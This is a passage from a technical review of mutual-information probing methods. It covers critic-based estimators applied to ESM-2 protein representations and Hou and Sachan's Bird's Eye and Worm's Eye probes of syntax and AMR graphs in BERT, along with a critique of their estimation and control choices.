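Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe the method as free from the confounding that a trained probe causes, which is true insofar as no probe learns the answer from labels. But the encoder is also a trained network, and it determines which information the codes retain. A different encoder could change the result of a comparison, much as a different probe family can change a ranking by V-information.

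### An audit of critics on protein models

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested how reliable critics are on the hidden states of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. In proteins, the effect of one mutation often depends on others. Using data on nearly 150,000 variants of a protein with changes at four positions, they used critics to estimate how much information the hidden states contained about interactions involving one, two, three or all four positions.

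In an earlier run, ESM-2 seemed to lose information about interactions of three or four positions faster than about simpler ones, with a difference of −0.107. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the sign depended on how the researchers formed the unrelated pairs. They also retrained one critic on two machines with the same code and seed, and got −0.064 on one and +0.623 on the other.

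The variance theorem does not explain these differences, because it assumes a perfect critic and describes variation between samples. Here the data were the same and the trained critics differed. In a related comparison of simple and complex interactions at a single layer, CPC, usually the stable choice, gave −0.116, 0.041 and 0.091 with three seeds. MINE and SMILE each kept the same sign across seeds, but their estimates depended on the pairing scheme. One common scheme gave only about 70 to 74% of the value that other schemes gave for the same trained critic.

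Even stable estimates can be wrong. In a test with artificial data, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues hid one informative number in a single direction of a noisy vector with 5,120 dimensions. With 7,352 training examples, MINE, SMILE and another clipped estimator gave similar results across seeds but underestimated the mutual information. When the researchers gave a critic the right direction, it recovered 93% of the 0.59 nats. The dependence has only one underlying dimension, so low dimensionality alone doesn't ensure that a critic will succeed. In this test almost every direction contains only noise, whereas Abdelaleem and colleagues' random networks spread the shared variables over all 500 outputs.

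Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend at least three runs with different seeds and at least two ways of forming unrelated pairs. They also used ridge regression, a linear method that always gives the same result on the same data. Averaged over ESM-2's layers above the input, it explained 98% of the variance for single positions and 82% for interactions among all four positions. These figures measure only what a linear predictor can use, and part of the decline may come from noisier measurements of the complex interactions.

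## Mutual information between representations and whole linguistic graphs

Most of the probes so far predict one label per word, but a parse is a graph that connects all the words of a sentence. The structural probe, the usual tool for syntax trees, tests only for the distance between words and the depth of each word in the tree. Hou and Sachan's Bird's Eye probe estimates how much information BERT's vectors contain about the whole graph.

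Hou and Sachan studied two kinds of graph. In the dependency trees of the Penn Treebank, each word links to the word it depends on grammatically. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) links the concepts in a sentence by their roles, such as who does what. It leaves out articles, plurals and tense, and its graphs can contain loops. An alignment program matched the AMR nodes with words. The probe ignores the direction and type of the links in both kinds of graph.

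### The graph embedding

Hou and Sachan first used DeepWalk to give each node a vector of 128 numbers. DeepWalk takes 100 random walks of length ten from every node, moving to a random neighbour at each step. It then treats the walks as sentences and the nodes as words, and trains Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, to predict which nodes occur close together.

Let G be the graph, Z its node vectors and R BERT's vectors. I(R; Z) equals I(R; G) if Z determines G. If Z loses part of the graph, I(R; Z) can be lower than I(R; G) but not higher, by the data-processing inequality.

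To check how much of the graph the node vectors preserve, Hou and Sachan trained MLPs to predict from two nodes' vectors whether the nodes are linked. They report the AUC, the probability that the MLP scores a random linked pair above a random unlinked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Hidden layers | Syntax trees (AUC) | AMR graphs (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.549 |
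| 2 | 0.964 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.916 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.919 |

Without a hidden layer, the probe scores a pair of nodes by adding one number for each node. It can learn which nodes tend to have many links, but not whether two nodes are close to each other.

The deeper MLPs recover most of the structure. A tree of 20 words has 19 linked pairs and 171 unlinked ones, so at an AUC of 0.981, an average of about three unlinked pairs outrank each linked pair. For an AMR graph of the same size, the number is about 13 even with the best MLP.

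### The critic and the MIG score

Hou and Sachan estimate I(R; Z) with MINE. Their critic takes one word's BERT vector and one node vector, maps each to 64 numbers with a linear layer, and turns these into a single score with a second layer. Each sentence is one training batch, and they shuffle the word vectors to create the unrelated pairs.

Syntax trees and AMR graphs may contain different amounts of information, so the raw estimates are hard to compare. Hou and Sachan therefore rescale them. With N for random vectors and Î for an estimate, the score is

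MIG = [Î(R; Z) − Î(N; Z)] / [Î(Z; Z) − Î(N; Z)]

A MIG of 0 means the representation is no more informative about the graph embedding than random vectors are, and a MIG of 1 means it is as informative as the embedding itself.

### Results for BERT

Hou and Sachan plot the MIG scores without printing the values, so this paragraph gives only the relative levels they describe. BERT-base and BERT-large scored quite high for syntax and lower for AMR. The syntax scores began to fall in the upper layers, especially in BERT-large, while the AMR scores were steady across the layers.

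The two baselines, GloVe and ELMo's layer 0, give each word the same vector in every context. Both scored lower than BERT on syntax, but the gap on AMR was not significant. Hou and Sachan conclude that BERT encodes much syntactic structure and some semantic structure. The AMR result weakens the semantic half of this conclusion, because BERT's score may mostly reflect what a word on its own suggests about its usual place in a graph.

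### Worm's Eye

The Worm's Eye variant asks how much of the estimate comes from one part of the graph. It adds noise to the node vectors of one type of word, or to the nodes at both ends of one type of link. With Z′ for the partly noisy embedding, the score is

MIL = 1 − [Î(R; Z′) − Î(N; Z)] / [Î(R; Z) − Î(N; Z)]

MIL is the share of the estimated information that the noise removes. Hou and Sachan applied the same amount of noise to each part of speech and type of relation in BERT-base's output layer. Singular proper nouns had the highest MIL of the five parts of speech, and plural nouns had the lowest. The link between a verb and its subject had the lowest MIL of the five grammatical relations. In AMR, links between items in a list had lower MIL than the arguments of verbs.

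A low MIL for subjects does not necessarily mean that BERT encodes subjects poorly. Noise on a verb's node vector also damages its information about the verb's object and adverbs. Some types of word also have a more predictable place in the tree than others. A determiner, for example, almost always has a single link.

### Estimates from the training data

Hou and Sachan take the estimate directly from the training objective. They argue that a test set is unnecessary because the critic is simple and is meant to estimate mutual information, not to predict. But a critic that memorises which word vector belongs with which node vector raises the objective without finding any regularity.

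The training curve does not show when the estimate passes the true value, so Abdelaleem and colleagues use held-out data to decide when to stop training. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) uses the same rule. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* instead trains the critic on one part of the data and computes the bound on another.

Memorisation probably had little effect on the syntax results, because the critic has only about 57,000 weights and the treebank has about 920,000 words. The random control's estimate was less than a thousandth of the upper control's in absolute value, which is further evidence against memorisation if each word kept the same random vector throughout training. A critic that could memorise would then have given a clearly positive estimate. If the vectors changed on every pass, the critic had nothing to memorise, so the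 control could not show whether memorisation affected the other results.

Small batches are another source of error. Belghazi and colleagues note that MINE's gradients are biased when they are computed from a batch instead of the full dataset, and Hou and Sachan use a low learning rate to limit this bias. Each of their batches is a single sentence. If the shuffling stays within the sentence, it leaves no word in its original place about 37% of the time. In those batches, a critic can give correct pairs extremely high scores without penalty.

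Hou and Sachan averaged every estimate over 20 runs, which makes the random error about 4.5 times smaller but doesn't reduce any error common to all the runs. They also argue that subtracting the random control corrects for the gap between the estimate and the true value. But the control is so close to zero that subtracting it changes almost nothing, and a critic that is accurate for independent variables can still be far off when the mutual information is high.

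### The noise in the upper control

The node vectors are continuous, so their mutual information with themselves is infinite. Hou and Sachan replace Î(Z; Z) with Î(Z + ε; Z), where ε is a small amount of noise whose size they do not state.

The true value of this control depends heavily on ε. If the 128 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mutual information is 295 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 589 nats when it has a standard deviation of 0.01. That increase would halve the MIG of every representation. The critic's estimate may never reach such values, in which case the denominator depends on the critic's limits instead.

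An appendix tests the estimator by mixing the node vectors with random noise. At a noise level of 40%, for example, each vector is 60% original and 40% noise. The table gives the estimated information between the noisy and original vectors, as a percentage of the estimate without noise.

| Noise level (%) | Syntax trees (%) | AMR graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 62.2 | 51.9 |
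| 50 | 38.6 | 20.4 |
| 70 | 22.1 | 3.7 |
| 90 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The critic's estimates always fall as noise increases, so they put these cases in the right order, but their scale is less convincing. The true value is infinite without noise and finite at 10% noise, yet the estimate for syntax trees falls by only 8%. This suggests that the estimate had already levelled off far below the true value.

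A representation that contained each graph embedding with 50% noise would have a MIG of about 0.39 for syntax but 0.20 for AMR. This may be because the AMR vectors are smaller, so the same noise distorts them more. MIG was meant to make the two kinds of graph comparable, but this test gives no evidence that it does. BERT's lower scores for AMR may therefore be partly due to MIG's scale.

### Embeddings fitted sentence by sentence

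Hou and Sachan run DeepWalk separately on each sentence. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) explains that DeepWalk's objective depends only on dot products between node vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. The coordinate systems of two separately embedded graphs are therefore arbitrarily rotated relative to each other, so a classifier trained on single node vectors from one graph gets essentially random input from the other.

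Tasks that compare two nodes of the same graph, such as link prediction, do not have this problem. The AUC check is such a task, so its high scores do not show that single node vectors are comparable across sentences. The critic, however, receives only one node vector at a time, paired with a BERT vector that contains no information about the rotation. If the rotations were completely random, every direction would be equally likely for a node vector, and only its length could give the critic any information about the graph. I(R; Z) would then be small even if a parser could recover the entire tree from the representation.

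The upper control and the noise test don't reveal this either, because both compare node vectors with noisy copies of themselves, which have the same rotation.

BERT's high MIG for syntax then needs an explanation. One possibility is that a node vector's length reflects how many links the node has. Another is that the rotations were not random. If DeepWalk gives the first node the same initial vector in every sentence, and does likewise for the second node and so on, the trained vectors may still reflect a word's position in the sentence. BERT's vectors encode that position, while GloVe and ELMo's layer 0 do not, so this could also account for part of BERT's advantage over the baselines. Replacing each parse with a random tree over the same words would test this, since a MIG that stayed high could not be measuring syntax.

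### What a small critic can extract

Even a perfect estimate would not answer the original question, because all contextual representations have the same mutual information with the parse. This follows from the equal-information theorem, which *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) applies to syntax trees. Unless many sentences share a vector in BERT's upper layers, syntax scores must fall there because the critic can extract less of the information, not because the mutual information is lower.

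MIG is thus closer to usable information, with the critic in place of the predictor family V. By Hou and Sachan's description, this family is very limited. The critic's first layer is linear, so together with the second layer it reduces to

f(r, z) = σ(u·r + v·z + c)

where σ is the activation function, and u, v and c are learned. Unless the software contains a step that the description omits, the critic reads one number from the word vector and one from the node vector, and adds them. The MLPs in the AUC check also received two vectors side by side, and they did poorly until they had at least two hidden layers.

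This weakens the paper's case against ordinary probes. Hou and Sachan trained MLPs to predict links from BERT's vectors and found that the results depended mostly on the number of layers. For links between a preposition and its object, the AUC rose from 0.62 with a linear probe to 0.99 with five hidden layers, and adding layers also changed the ranking of the relations. They say the size of the critic is not an issue because one can choose the highest estimate. But they also recommend a two-layer critic as a compromise between accuracy and computation, so in practice MIG also depends on the choice of network.

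A parser can estimate the same mutual information without a graph embedding. The parser in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* transforms each word's vector with an MLP, scores every pair of words, and converts the scores into probabilities for which word each one depends on. The word it depends on is a discrete label, so the parser's cross-entropy on new sentences gives a lower bound on the mutual information, as it does for part of speech. The parser compares two word vectors directly, so arbitrary rotations do not affect the estimate.

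Other studies report how much of the graph a probe recovers. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains structural probes on the treebank's standard training sections, holds out others for development and testing, and measures the share of correct links, both overall and for each relation. *AST-Probe* (2022) recovers complete syntax trees of computer code from five language models and reports an F₁ score. These results also depend on the probe, but a share of correct links is easier to interpret than a MIG of 0.6.

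### Later uses of the same approach

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) used MINE to estimate the mutual information between BERT's fourth-layer vectors and each word's depth in the parse tree. For the original BERT, the estimate was 2.7 nats for the full vector, 2.2 for its first half and 2.6 for its second half. The estimates for the two halves add up to much more than the estimate for the full vector, so Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT stores syntax redundantly.

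Memorisation is a more serious concern here. The critic had about 1.2 million weights and trained for 50 passes on 5,000 examples from the treebank, or roughly 100,000 words if each example is a sentence. The description mentions no held-out data. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the depth, and an entropy of 2.7 nats requires at least 15 different depths, all about equally common. Most words in a dependency tree lie at a few shallow depths, so the estimate is probably too high. If a critic can memorise the answers from either half, the two halves will look redundant whatever they contain. The equal-information theorem also predicts this result, without any special redundancy, if each half alone distinguishes all the inputs.

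Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, applied the approach to graphs of facts, studying ERNIE and K-Adapter, two methods that add such facts to a language model. They trained a network to turn the original model's vectors into the enhanced model's by passing information along the graph's links. They used the MINE bound as the training objective and did not report a MIG score. They counted a fact as integrated if its link received an attention weight above 0.1. By this standard, both methods integrated fewer than 30% of the facts.

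Here the bound only has to guide training, so its exact value matters less than in Bird's Eye. Hou and colleagues also checked the result against the models' behaviour and found that leaving out the facts marked as not integrated did not reduce performance. The 30% figure still depends on the 0.1 threshold, which they chose heuristically.
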